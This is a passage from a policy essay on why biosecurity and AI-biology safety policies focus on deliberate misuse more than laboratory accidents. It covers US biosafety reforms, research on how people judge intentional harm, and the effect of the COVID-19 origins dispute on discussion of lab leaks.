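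Private laboratories can escape official notice. In Reedley, California, an illegal biotech company was storing human pathogens without proper biosafety measures, and officials found it largely by luck. In Las Vegas, local officials found another suspected laboratory in a house after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill", according to Lawfare. Investigators sent more than 1,000 samples for testing, but in March 2026 the FBI said many of the materials had degraded in poor storage.

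Security rules can have the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new screening system applies to federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to others. The gap for private laboratories is therefore weak evidence that the United States neglects accidents in particular. It also exists because an agency can attach a condition to a grant much more easily than Congress can pass a law.

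### Reforms since 2025

In May 2025, a White House executive order halted federally funded research that it called dangerous gain-of-function work. It also cancelled a stricter policy on high-risk research a day before it was due to take effect. Gillum reports that universities had already rewritten their procedures for that policy, and that some had converted laboratories to higher containment. The order called for a replacement within 120 days, but the government took almost 15 months, releasing it in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the replacement looks at the possible consequences of an experiment instead of relying on a short list of pathogens.

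NIH has been reforming ordinary biosafety separately. It announced the effort in September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and published a draft policy the following August. The draft would extend biosafety review to natural pathogens and let committees delegate the review of low-risk work. Its definition of a novel organism mentions AI. If the manual doesn't recommend containment for such an organism, committees would have to ask NIH what containment it needs. This requirement would help in Tom Inglesby's scenario of a scientist who builds an AI-designed virus to test it.

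The draft would also improve accident records. Institutions would have to notify NIH of certain serious incidents, including possible laboratory infections, within 24 hours. According to an NIH comparison (2026), incident reports are now available through freedom of information requests, but under the draft every institution would post its reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses, and NIH could not use them to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. This resembles the registry GovAI proposed, although it would not be specific to AI.

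The draft would still not cover institutions without NIH funding, though NIH encourages them to follow it. ABSA International had asked for a framework that applied regardless of funding source, but NIH's influence over institutions comes mainly from its grants. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

Some specialists want a single agency for biosafety and biosecurity. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, propose an independent body that would take over the select agent programme, import permits and oversight of high-risk research. It would cover private and classified work and sit outside agencies that fund research, such as NIH. They admit that creating it would be politically difficult, and covering private laboratories would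 take new legislation. NTI (2025) also called for a national agency, arguing that the current division of responsibility leaves gaps and could stifle innovation.

A bill in Congress that responds to the Reedley case would do less. Office of Rep. Kiley's *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill* presents such laboratories as a danger to both community safety and national security. The bill would require distributors to keep records of the dangerous organisms they supply. According to PolicyRisk, the president's National Security Advisor would choose one federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories periodically. The bill gives this choice to a security official, even though people near the Las Vegas house fell ill, which is a biosafety matter if the laboratory was the cause.

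### When companies overlook biosecurity

In some parts of biotechnology, security gets less attention than safety. *Integrating safety, security, sustainability, and social responsibility principles into the U.S. bioeconomy* (Attal-Juncqua, Getz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2023 interviews with 31 company leaders and academics, mostly members of a biomanufacturing network set up by the Defense Department. Most participants understood safety as protecting workers, consumers and the environment. When asked about security, most talked about intellectual property, supply chains, export controls or hacking.

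Only a few participants were interested in biosecurity, and much of the discussion of security came from a handful of interviews. One participant said that people funded by the Defense Department think about safety and security "because you're forced to", while entrepreneurs tend to think about intellectual property.

The group was small, and half of the people invited did not take part. Many participants make foods, chemicals or materials, so they may have little that a terrorist would want to steal. They also considered whether a product was safe to eat as part of safety, which has nothing to do with pathogens escaping. Even so, the interviews are evidence against the idea that everyone naturally worries more about attackers. People in this industry seem to have noticed the risks that their regulators, customers and competitors raised, and the same could be true of AI companies.

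### Who advises AI developers

The best evidence on this point would be a count of each developer's staff, advisers and outside testers who used to work in biosafety. Published accounts of particular tests give only a partial picture. SecureBio, Deloitte and Sentinel Bio are among the outside organisations that ran, graded or paid for the tests described earlier, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence spoke to the press about the company's five biology cases. None of these roles requires experience of preventing laboratory infections, though some of the people involved may well have it.

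Working biologists do take part in the tests, but often as subjects or as a standard of comparison. The tests draw on their knowledge of how to make experiments succeed, which an attacker would also need, but make little use of their knowledge of how people get infected.

Many virologists are also unfamiliar with the discussion. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) analysed 20 interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists, after the researchers approached 84 people in 2024. Very few of those interviewed had a good understanding of the policy debate about AI and biology. Most did not know how developers test models for dangerous abilities, so the researchers had to narrow their questions after the first few interviews. The virologists overwhelmingly wanted experts in virology and AI to help write policy, and mentioned national security experts less often.

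Several of the virologists' worries had little to do with attackers. They feared that AI would give people wrong information, or that young scientists who relied on it would lose the ability to tell why an experiment had failed. Many had trouble seeing why anyone planning to misuse biology would need AI, since deadly options already exist in nature. These virologists might have given AI companies a different list of priorities. However, they were talking about the models of 2024, and virologists are not biosafety officers.

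Government institutes may have had a similar slant from the start. Walsh and Gronvall note that President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made the US AI Safety Institute the lead body for guidelines on AI in the life sciences. An institute given this work by a national security document is likely to consult security experts first. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress, acknowledges both biosafety and biosecurity concerns, but its title mentions only biosecurity.

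Even if most of these advisers come from the security side, that would not prove that they caused the focus on misuse. A company already worried about attackers would naturally hire people who understood them. If companies chose their thresholds before they chose their advisers, the advisers' backgrounds explain much less. The history of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Gronvall works, also shows that background is an imperfect guide to opinion.

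### How far the fields have merged

One objection to this account is that the two professions are no longer separate. Many institutions now manage the risks of accidents and theft together, as "biorisk management", and ABSA International describes itself as an association for both fields. GAO found that policymakers had added security to some biosafety documents. The laboratory manual, for example, now recommends vetting staff, protecting computer systems and tracking inventories. Under NIH's draft policy, biosafety committees would consider biosecurity measures where appropriate.

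The research literature has merged to some extent too. *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025* (Pillai, Morse and Bakanidze, 2026) introduces 13 papers on both subjects. Stephen Morse, one of the editors, helped design the original select agent rules. One paper modelled 192 scenarios in which a worker in a high-containment laboratory became infected, and found that frequent testing and quick isolation made an outbreak less likely. Others dealt with AI, but the editors' summaries mostly connect it with misuse. A paper on laboratory quality management is a partial exception because it treats AI as one reason for laboratories to strengthen procedures that also prevent accidents.

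The objection is therefore right about laboratories, where the same person may test the safety cabinets and check who has a key to the freezer, but it is less convincing about AI policy. Schultz-Cherry, Bohn and Owens, writing for ABSA International and two other scientific and university bodies, had to ask the government to involve biosafety and biosecurity experts in writing its rules on high-risk research, a subject much closer to those experts' daily work than AI.

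The overlap between the two professions makes it easier for AI companies to get advice on accidents. A developer that wanted to ask applicants about containment could consult biosafety officers, who already ask researchers such questions and could also suggest what to ask about theft.

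## Why people judge deliberate harm as worse

Cushman (2015), in a review of research on moral judgement, says one of the field's oldest and most reliable findings is that people consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm. If officials and AI developers share this tendency, it could have drawn their attention to misuse even without security advisers, and whether or not misuse is the greater danger.

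### Dread and unfamiliarity

Much of the research on how people perceive risk began with the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised the early work in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Two scales accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The second, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

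The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

An engineered pandemic would score high on both scales whether a terrorist or a careless technician started it. Neither scale measures whether anyone meant harm, and people fear nuclear power largely because of accidents. Dread may therefore help explain why AI policy deals with pandemics but not needle pricks, which are familiar and rarely hurt more than one person. It doesn't explain why the same policy would leave out accidents that could start a pandemic.

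### Probability neglect

When people feel strong emotions about a possible outcome, they tend to focus on how bad it would be rather than how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" and used it in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) to explain why people are often far more concerned about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks. He thought terrorists understood this well enough to exploit it.

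*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments that show the effect. In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, they offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to face a painful but harmless electric shock, and the price was the same whether the chance of a shock was 1% or 100%.

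Probability neglect is easy to confuse with concern about the catastrophic tail because both lead people to worry about unlikely disasters. But someone who multiplies probability by damage will worry ten times as much if the probability rises tenfold, whereas the people in the arsenic experiment hardly reacted.

By that standard, specialists on AI and biology do not seem especially prone to neglecting probability. Righetti's forecast mostly estimates how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic. Uplift trials serve the same purpose, and someone who cared only about the worst outcome would have little reason to fund one. WHO's advice that assessors may disregard likelihood for biosecurity risks is closer to probability neglect. However, WHO recommends this openly as a method, and the likelihood of an attack that has never happened is very hard to estimate.

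Probability neglect, like dread, applies to accidents too. A vivid account of a virus escaping from a laboratory could make people ignore the odds just as easily as an account of an attack. Psychologists therefore need evidence about intent itself to explain why people focus more on attacks than on accidents.

### The dry river

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by the Princeton University psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, reports seven studies of whether people see deliberate harm as larger, and not only as more blameworthy.

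In the first study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. One group read that the executive had made a mistake. The other read that the executive had chosen the investment on purpose, so that employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, people who thought the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

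A rating like this has no correct answer, so Ames and Fiske also asked people to estimate a sum. In this study, 55 participants read about a town that had run short of water, then watched the costs flash by on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. Participants who did not think anyone had caused the shortage on purpose guessed $2,753 on average, about 4% too low. Those who read that a man had deliberately diverted the river guessed $5,120, or 79% too high.

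The error persisted when Ames and Fiske offered money for accurate answers. It also persisted when they gave participants a separate space for punitive damages, the extra payment a court may impose as punishment. Without that space, some participants might have inflated the total to punish the man. *Intent to Harm*, a release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports Ames and Fiske's conclusion that people may perceive intentional harm as "intrinsically more damaging".

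Accounts of the comparison group differ. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, but the publisher's release and *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a post on a psychology blog, say the cause was a natural drought. If the release and the post are right, the dollar figures compare deliberate harm with a drought, and only the less exact ratings of the chief executive compare it with a human mistake. A laboratory accident is more like the mistake, because someone is usually to blame.

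Blame seems to drive the effect. In the studies where one person caused the harm, whether deliberately or not, Ames and Fiske measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish that person, and this accounted for the difference in their estimates of harm. Ames and Fiske later measured the desire to blame more directly in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, by recording how hard, how fast and for how long people would work to assign blame. If so, a laboratory that ignored repeated warnings might provoke nearly as much exaggeration as an attacker, while a careful but unlucky one would provoke very little.

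### How well the finding has held up

No independent team seems to have directly replicated the river study, which is a reason for caution. A project reported by Zwaan, Nosek and Errington tried to repeat 274 findings from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, but succeeded with only about half.

However, several studies have found something similar with other methods. Scientific American also describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, in which people read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a vegetative state. Readers who thought the nurse had done it on purpose credited the patient with more mental abilities than readers who thought it was an accident. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm of cultural borrowing at 4.49 on average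 when the borrower had bad intentions and 2.32 when the intentions were good.

Participants in these studies gave opinions about harm or suffering, so the results cannot show that anyone made a mistake. Only the river study compared people's estimates with a known total, so the claim that intent distorts judgements of the size of a harm depends heavily on that study.

### Explosions and epidemics

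Droughts are very different from epidemics. Slovic and William Burns, who studies public responses to terrorism, tested a closer comparison by asking students in San Diego County to imagine disasters at a local theme park. *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* describes how they varied whether the event was terrorism, whether it involved an explosion or an infectious disease, and whether it caused 0, 15 or 495 casualties. Terrorism and the type of disaster influenced the students' reactions most. Once Burns and Slovic accounted for these and other features, such as negligence, the number of casualties made little difference.

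In *The Diffusion of Fear*, Burns and Slovic (2008) then used the survey to build a computer model of fear in a city of one million adults. They simulated an anthrax attack, a bomb and an accidental propane explosion, each killing 500 people.

| Event | Strength of the "risk signal", set in advance | Length of investigation, set in advance | Adults afraid after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
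| Bomb | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

In Burns and Slovic's model, people fear attacks more than accidents, but the output can't confirm that this gap exists because the model assumes much of it. Burns and Slovic chose the "risk signal", meaning how strongly an event suggests further danger, using the survey and conversations with emergency workers. This signal has 85% of the weight in the formula that determines how quickly the investigation grows, which in turn drives television coverage and fear.

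The figures don't support a simple effect of intent either. The bomb and the propane tank are the closest match, since both are explosions. Fear peaked much higher after the bomb, but two months later the two differed by only four percentage points. The bomb and anthrax attacks differed by 20 points, which Burns and Slovic attribute mainly to the longer anthrax investigation. The speed of the community's response mattered even more. If local groups took an average of five days to start reassuring people after the anthrax attack, 62% were still afraid two months later, compared with 20% if they took one day.

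Burns and Slovic did not simulate an accidental release of anthrax, which would have been the most useful comparison here. They thought the propane accident caused less fear partly because people are familiar with propane and emergency crews know how to handle it. Neither is true of an escaped virus. They also warned that negligence might cause widespread outrage.

*Flu, Risks, and Videotape* (Rosoff, John and Prager, 2012) compared an attack with a laboratory accident. The researchers showed 600 people in the Washington and Los Angeles areas invented local news reports about a flu epidemic that grew worse over 15 days. Some participants learned that terrorists had released the virus, some that it had come from an accident at a medical laboratory, and some that nobody knew the cause. The researchers also varied whether the outbreak was nearby or on the opposite coast, and tracked people's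 feelings, beliefs and plans to avoid the danger as the story developed.

As the epidemic grew, people thought the virus of unknown origin was riskier than those attributed to terrorists or a laboratory, and they were more likely to plan to avoid it. Whether the cause was known therefore mattered more than whether it was terrorists or a laboratory. This fits Slovic's idea that unfamiliar dangers seem riskier, but it fits poorly with the view that intent dominates people's reactions, at least while they are deciding how to protect themselves from a disease. Someone who might catch the flu tomorrow has little practical reason to care whether it was released deliberately.

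The difference in tasks may explain some of the difference from Ames and Fiske's results. Their participants judged damage that had already happened, while Rosoff and colagues' participants faced a danger that was still growing. AI developers, by contrast, have to judge disasters that have not begun. Nearly all of this work on disasters predates COVID-19, and people who have lived through a pandemic may react differently to a story about one.

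### When the judgement is reasonable

People can hold that deliberate harm is a greater wrong than accidental harm without misjudging its size. Someone who says that murder is worse than a fatal car crash knows that the victim dies in both cases. There is good evidence that people draw this moral distinction. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, a 2020 study, found again that people judge a harmful act much less severely when the person who did it meant no harm. That is a judgement about wrongness, so evidence about the amount of damage can't show it to be false.

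People also have practical reasons to treat deliberate harm differently. A town that learns its river was diverted on purpose knows it has an enemy, who may strike again. The employees in the first study had a similar reason to worry about their chief executive's next decision, so participants who rated the deliberate loss higher may have been counting future harm that the story only implied. Attackers, unlike accidents, can also adapt to new defences.

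Another difference is that the activities that cause accidents often have benefits. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, critics of American spending on counterterrorism, examined arguments against comparing deaths from terrorism with deaths in bathtubs, including that bathtubs are useful and terrorism isn't, that terrorism damages trust, and that it makes people feel helpless. They found all of these arguments unconvincing. The point about benefits still has some force in biology, since society may accept some risk of accidents in return for vaccines but gets nothing in return for the risk of an attack. That is a reason to tolerate more accidents, but not to pass up cheap ways of preventing them.

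The hardest policy question is whether a government should pay more to prevent deliberate harm than to prevent an equally deadly misfortune. Some people think the state has a special duty to protect its citizens from other people's malice. Others would spend the money wherever it is expected to save the most lives. Experiments can't settle this, but officials should at least make the choice consciously. They can say how much extra weight they think attacks deserve, but if they have unknowingly exaggerated the damage, they have already added some weight and may then add more for moral reasons.

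In the river study, people who blamed a culprit gave estimates 1.86 times as high as those who didn't. Nobody has shown that this ratio applies to forecasts of deaths, but suppose it did. In the earlier invented example, where each attack killed 2 million people, escapes caused an average of 5,000 deaths a year before AI and attacks caused 2,000. The error would raise the estimate for attacks to 3,720, still fewer than escapes. After AI, escapes caused an average of 10,000 deaths a year and attacks caused 8,000. The error would then raise the estimate for attacks to almost 14,900, more than escapes. A bias of this size could therefore reverse a close comparison, but it could not make a reasonable person ignore accidents altogether, which the thresholds in most AI policies come close to doing.

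### From the public to policy

Officials and company staff might focus on malicious misuse because they share the public's biases, or because they judge the risks accurately but give in to public pressure.

The best evidence that professionals share the effect comes from judges and attorneys. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated the harm in a series of stories from 1 to 9. The deliberate and accidental stories covered an equivalent range of harms, but all three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated deliberate harm similarly to the comparison group but rated accidental harm lower. However, lawyers attach importance to intent throughout their careers, so a biosafety officer, who works to prevent accidents, might well answer differently.

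Researchers disagree about whether governments neglect probabilities. In Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), Burns wrote that risk analysts and policymakers do consider probabilities and are mystified by the public's reaction to terrorism. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probabilities just as the public does, because officials are human and have to respond to voters. Their examples include shark attacks and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Neither argument is based on a test of officials.

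Companies may also want credit for responding to a risk. In a related paper, Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that organisations are especially likely to overreact when they can get such credit. Anthropic, for example, was praised for disclosing attempts at misuse, but the praise cannot have caused its strict biology safeguards, which it had put in place well before then.

Ames and Fiske suggested, as a possible consequence of their findings, that governments overspend on preventing murder and terrorism at the expense of problems such as malnutrition. In their follow-up paper, they say only that society "may" spend more on intentional harms. None of the studies described here tested the people who set biosecurity budgets or write AI companies' safety policies, or traced a budget or safeguard to the bias. The bias could plausibly affect AI policy, but these studies don't show that it does.

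Researchers could test part of this explanation cheaply. They could give officials and AI company staff descriptions of a pandemic with the same virus, number of deaths and chance of happening again, varying only whether it began with an attack or a laboratory accident. Each person would then divide a fixed budget between several kinds of prevention. If people gave much less money to preventing the accident than to preventing the attack, intent alone would probably explain at least some of the focus on misuse. The test would not show that this bias had shaped any actual policy.

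The tendency to judge deliberate harm as worse cannot by itself explain why some groups focus on attackers and others on accidents, because nearly everyone shares it. The scientists at Asilomar and the biotechnology leaders whom Attal-Juncqua and colleagues interviewed presumably had it too, yet few of them concentrated on attackers. It can, however, make warnings about attackers more persuasive, as when Clarke set out to frighten the Cabinet in 1998.

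## How the COVID-19 origins dispute affected talk of laboratory accidents

Since 2020, anyone who warns that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic has risked appearing to take a side on whether COVID-19 began that way. This may help explain why specialists talk much more about attackers than about accidents. A scientist who raised the subject of accidents could expect anger from colleagues, abuse from strangers and an unwelcome association with President Trump, while warnings about bioterrorists drew little objection. AI companies wrote their first biological thresholds in 2023, during the dispute, and may have taken advice from people who had learned to avoid discussing accidents.

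This explanation holds only if talking about laboratory accidents had bad consequences for people, those consequences kept people quiet, and their silence affected AI policy. There is good evidence of the consequences and some evidence of the silence, but almost none connecting either to AI policy.

### The dispute since 2020

The COVID-19 virus may have passed to people from animals, as many earlier viruses did, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases. Wuhan has both a market that sold live animals and an institute that studied coronaviruses. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses*, a 2023 editorial, concluded that the available information cannot readily disprove either hypothesis and that a definitive answer is unlikely.

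In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned as a conspiracy theory any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not disclose that one of its organisers ran a non-profit that had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The next month, five biologists argued in "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine*, that nobody had engineered the virus, and added that they found no laboratory scenario plausible. *Could the new coronavirus have infected humans prior November 2019?* reports that American intelligence officials announced on 30 April 2020 that they were investigating both contact with animals and a laboratory accident.

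In March 2021, a joint study by WHO and China judged a laboratory origin extremely unlikely, but WHO's director-general wanted more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote to *Science* that both a laboratory origin and an animal origin deserved to be taken seriously. American intelligence agencies reexamined the question and disagreed. The FBI, the Energy Department and, from January 2025, the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, while several others leaned towards an animal origin, mostly with low confidence. They agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

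In April 2025, the Trump administration published *Lab Leak* (2025), a White House web page that presents a laboratory origin as the truth. It argues, among other things, that the virus has a feature not found in nature and that researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill in the autumn of 2019. Many virologists reject these arguments. Two months later, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the information needed to assess one.

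By 2026 much of the dispute was about individuals. The US health department moved to bar Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, from federal funding. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported an accusation by Tulsi Gabbard, the intelligence chief, against Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute during the pandemic. On 29 July, Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions from senators, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, and invoking it is not an admission of guilt. Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026) reports that a retired officer also disputed, in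 November, the claim that the intelligence agencies could not release any more records.

### Signs of reluctance

The most direct evidence that scientists weighed the political cost of discussing an accident comes from messages that Andrew Rambaut, Kristian Andersen and their colleagues on "Proximal Origin" exchanged in February 2020. A House subcommittee released the messages in 2023. Rambaut expected an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that, since they had no evidence of engineering and could not tell natural evolution from an escape, they should be content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, though he disliked the intrusion of politics into science. He later told Congress that scientific evidence had changed the group's view. The group may have both weighed the political cost and changed its view because of the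 evidence, and the messages concern one suspected accident rather than laboratory safety in general.

Others described a similar pressure. Alina Chan, a biologist who signed the 2021 letter to *Science*, told NBC News that scientists had not wanted to call publicly for an investigation because they feared being associated with Trump or becoming a tool for racists. Emails released in 2026 show that Baric worried others could use a public statement about the virus's origin and his laboratory's work for "nefarious purposes". U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for the release of such records, reported them in *Ralph Baric warned COVID statement could be used for 'nefarious purposes to shift blame,' email shows* (Kamb, 2026). Baric's worry is a reason for silence, but it does not show indifference to safety.

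The stigma seems to have attached first to the idea of a deliberately engineered virus and only then to accidents. *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy on the Origins of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic?*, a 2021 article by scientists, discusses this openly. The same scientists had written in mid-2020 that a laboratory origin was closer to a conspiracy theory than to an accepted scientific possibility, mainly because people were then talking about engineering. By 2021 the concern had moved to a possible lapse in biosafety, and scientists were more willing to consider it. If this is right, the silence about a possible accident in Wuhan was deepest for about a year and had begun to lift two years before AI companies published their first safety policies.

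Mueller (2023), in *Recombination between coronaviruses and synthetic RNAs and biorisk implications*, goes further and calls harm from well-intended research a "seemingly taboo" topic in biological risk assessment. But Mueller does not test this claim, and the rest of the article develops a speculative theory about how part of the virus could have arisen.

Some scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 faced abuse. In a 2021 survey by *Nature*, 15% of 321 scientists who had talked to the media about the pandemic reported death threats. The survey covered every aspect of the pandemic, including vaccines and treatments, and scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis* (Alwine, Goodrum and colleagues, 2024) deals specifically with the origins dispute. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *41 Science Professionals Decry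 Harms and Mistrust Caused By COVID Lab Leak Claim* (2024) describes scientists who left social media, turned down invitations to speak and took measures to protect their families. Some had moved to "less controversial and less timely topics".

This is good evidence of withdrawal, but it only partly fits the explanation. Alwine and colleagues describe what happened to scientists when other people promoted the laboratory leak theory, rather than scientists who got into trouble for asking for better containment. The abuse could still have made accidents harder to discuss, because a virologist whom strangers have accused of causing a pandemic may hear any question about laboratory safety as the start of another accusation.

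The withdrawal may not last, either. *Public backlash against science communicators*, a 2026 study, drew on interviews about hostility towards scientists in general. All the interviewees knew of or assumed some self-censorship, and one described a scientist who had announced an end to his research on COVID-19. But they rarely described the silence as total or permanent, and several had seen scientists come back.

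In private, many specialists were willing to consider an accident. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts in 2024. On average, they put the chance that a research accident caused the pandemic at about one in five and thought a natural origin much more likely. The survey did not measure how many of them would have said so in public, so it does not show whether the dispute discouraged public discussion of accidents.

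### What virologists say they object to

Virologists mostly reject the idea that they avoid the subject of safety. The fullest statement of their position is *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), written by 156 virologists. They complained that a small but vocal group had conflated legitimate questions about safe research with uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19. They considered both a laboratory origin and an animal origin plausible but thought the evidence for an animal origin was stronger. They also wrote, "Without qualification, appropriate precautions should be taken to minimize laboratory accidents."

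Other parts of the same article suggest some discomfort with discussing laboratory accidents. Goodrum and colleagues criticised a *USA Today* article on future pandemics for giving too much space to man-made threats and laboratory accidents, when most pandemics begin with animals. They asked scientists and public figures to limit speculation that could feed conspiracy theories, and warned that unfounded accusations would damage the partnerships with China that both countries need to detect new diseases. These concerns are reasonable, but a young scientist might well conclude that it was safer not to mention accidents. The group also wanted experts to decide on any new restrictions, with oversight from Congress but without legislation, which critics of virology could see as a request to be left alone.

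Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that the origin was unknown and that scientists had played down a laboratory origin too early. He accused Goodrum and colleagues of now denying that anyone had dismissed it, and thought both the playing down and the denial undermined public trust in science. He also thought they had exaggerated the benefits of risky gain-of-function research. The exchange took place in the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose editors-in-chief were among the 156, so the subject was still open to debate in virologists' own publications in 2023.

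Baric's case shows the same mixture of motives. In *Protecting strength and integrity in virology*, Bieniasz, Rice and colleagues (2026) wrote on behalf of three scientific societies that they knew of no evidence that Baric had broken the rules in force at the time, and that NIH and the relevant biosafety committees had approved the work. Their argument is about fairness and leaves open whether the rules were strict enough to prevent accidents.

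Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who insists that her field is well regulated, publicly argues with supporters of the laboratory leak theory and seems to enjoy it. In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, she objected to the NIH director's decision to invite one of them, Matt Ridley, to speak at the agency. In a satirical post of October 2026, she retold AI companies' security incidents as if their models were engineered viruses. One virus leaks from a laboratory and infects a competitor, another reaches Europe, and a bystander asks whether somebody should investigate before work continues. By the later instalments, the laboratories have admitted to thousands of breaches and still regulate themselves.

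The joke works only if readers agree that a breach of containment is serious and calls for outside oversight. Rasmussen complains that people demand this oversight of virologists, who already have rules to follow, but not of AI companies. She may be too confident about those rules, which have gaps for private laboratories, but she does not avoid the subject of accidents.

### The May 2025 order

In the United States, the dispute has also produced some of the strictest limits yet on research that could cause a catastrophic accident. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the White House's executive order of 5 May 2025, blames the Biden administration for weak oversight and for funding research in countries with little biosafety enforcement. It says such work continued "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices", which implies a laboratory origin without quite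 asserting one.

The order covers research that makes an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or changes it in one of several similar ways, if the result could have serious consequences for society. The administration has carried out the order slowly and unevenly.

| What the order required | Deadline | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End funding for this research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspend it elsewhere | Immediately | NIH began issuing notices within two days, and 40 projects remained paused in September 2026 |
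| Replace the 2024 policy on high-risk research | September 2025 | The government issued a replacement in July 2026 |
| Revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | August 2025 | New rules apply to federally funded science |
| Adopt a strategy for research without federal funding | November 2025 | A working group is to explore the options |

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Earlier policies required extra review of dangerous experiments, whereas this one bans federal funding for them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. A project to reconstruct an extinct virus, as scientists did with the 1918 influenza, could no longer get a federal grant. A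 new independent board must first review any project that might lead to a banned result. Scientists who fail to report that their work has moved into banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are both in place. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, though refusing may count against them if they apply for funding later.

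Some of the people who most wanted tighter rules are unhappy with the new ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky virus research, thinks the policy is so unclear that it could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 paused projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM would rather the government paid for safer facilities and better training, according to its chief strategy officer in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some critics of the policy therefore also want to prevent laboratory accidents.

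Although the officials behind this policy wanted to prevent another suspected laboratory leak, much of it concerns security against theft and misuse. Scientists whose work needs review by the board must submit a plan to reduce the risk. The policy's examples of safeguards are cybersecurity, limits on physical access, control over transfers of technology and warnings to journals before publication. The policy also requires proper training, but its list of examples includes no ventilation, protective equipment or other containment measure.

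The order may also have made accidents a more partisan subject. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* presented it mainly as another move in the origins dispute and gave little attention to whether the restrictions made sense regardless of what happened in Wuhan. KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) reported arrests and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses, including a case over mpox samples that apparently was unrelated to COVID-19. Accident reports are already incomplete, and technicians who fear prosecution or a funding ban have another reason not to file them.

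### AI in the same government's policies

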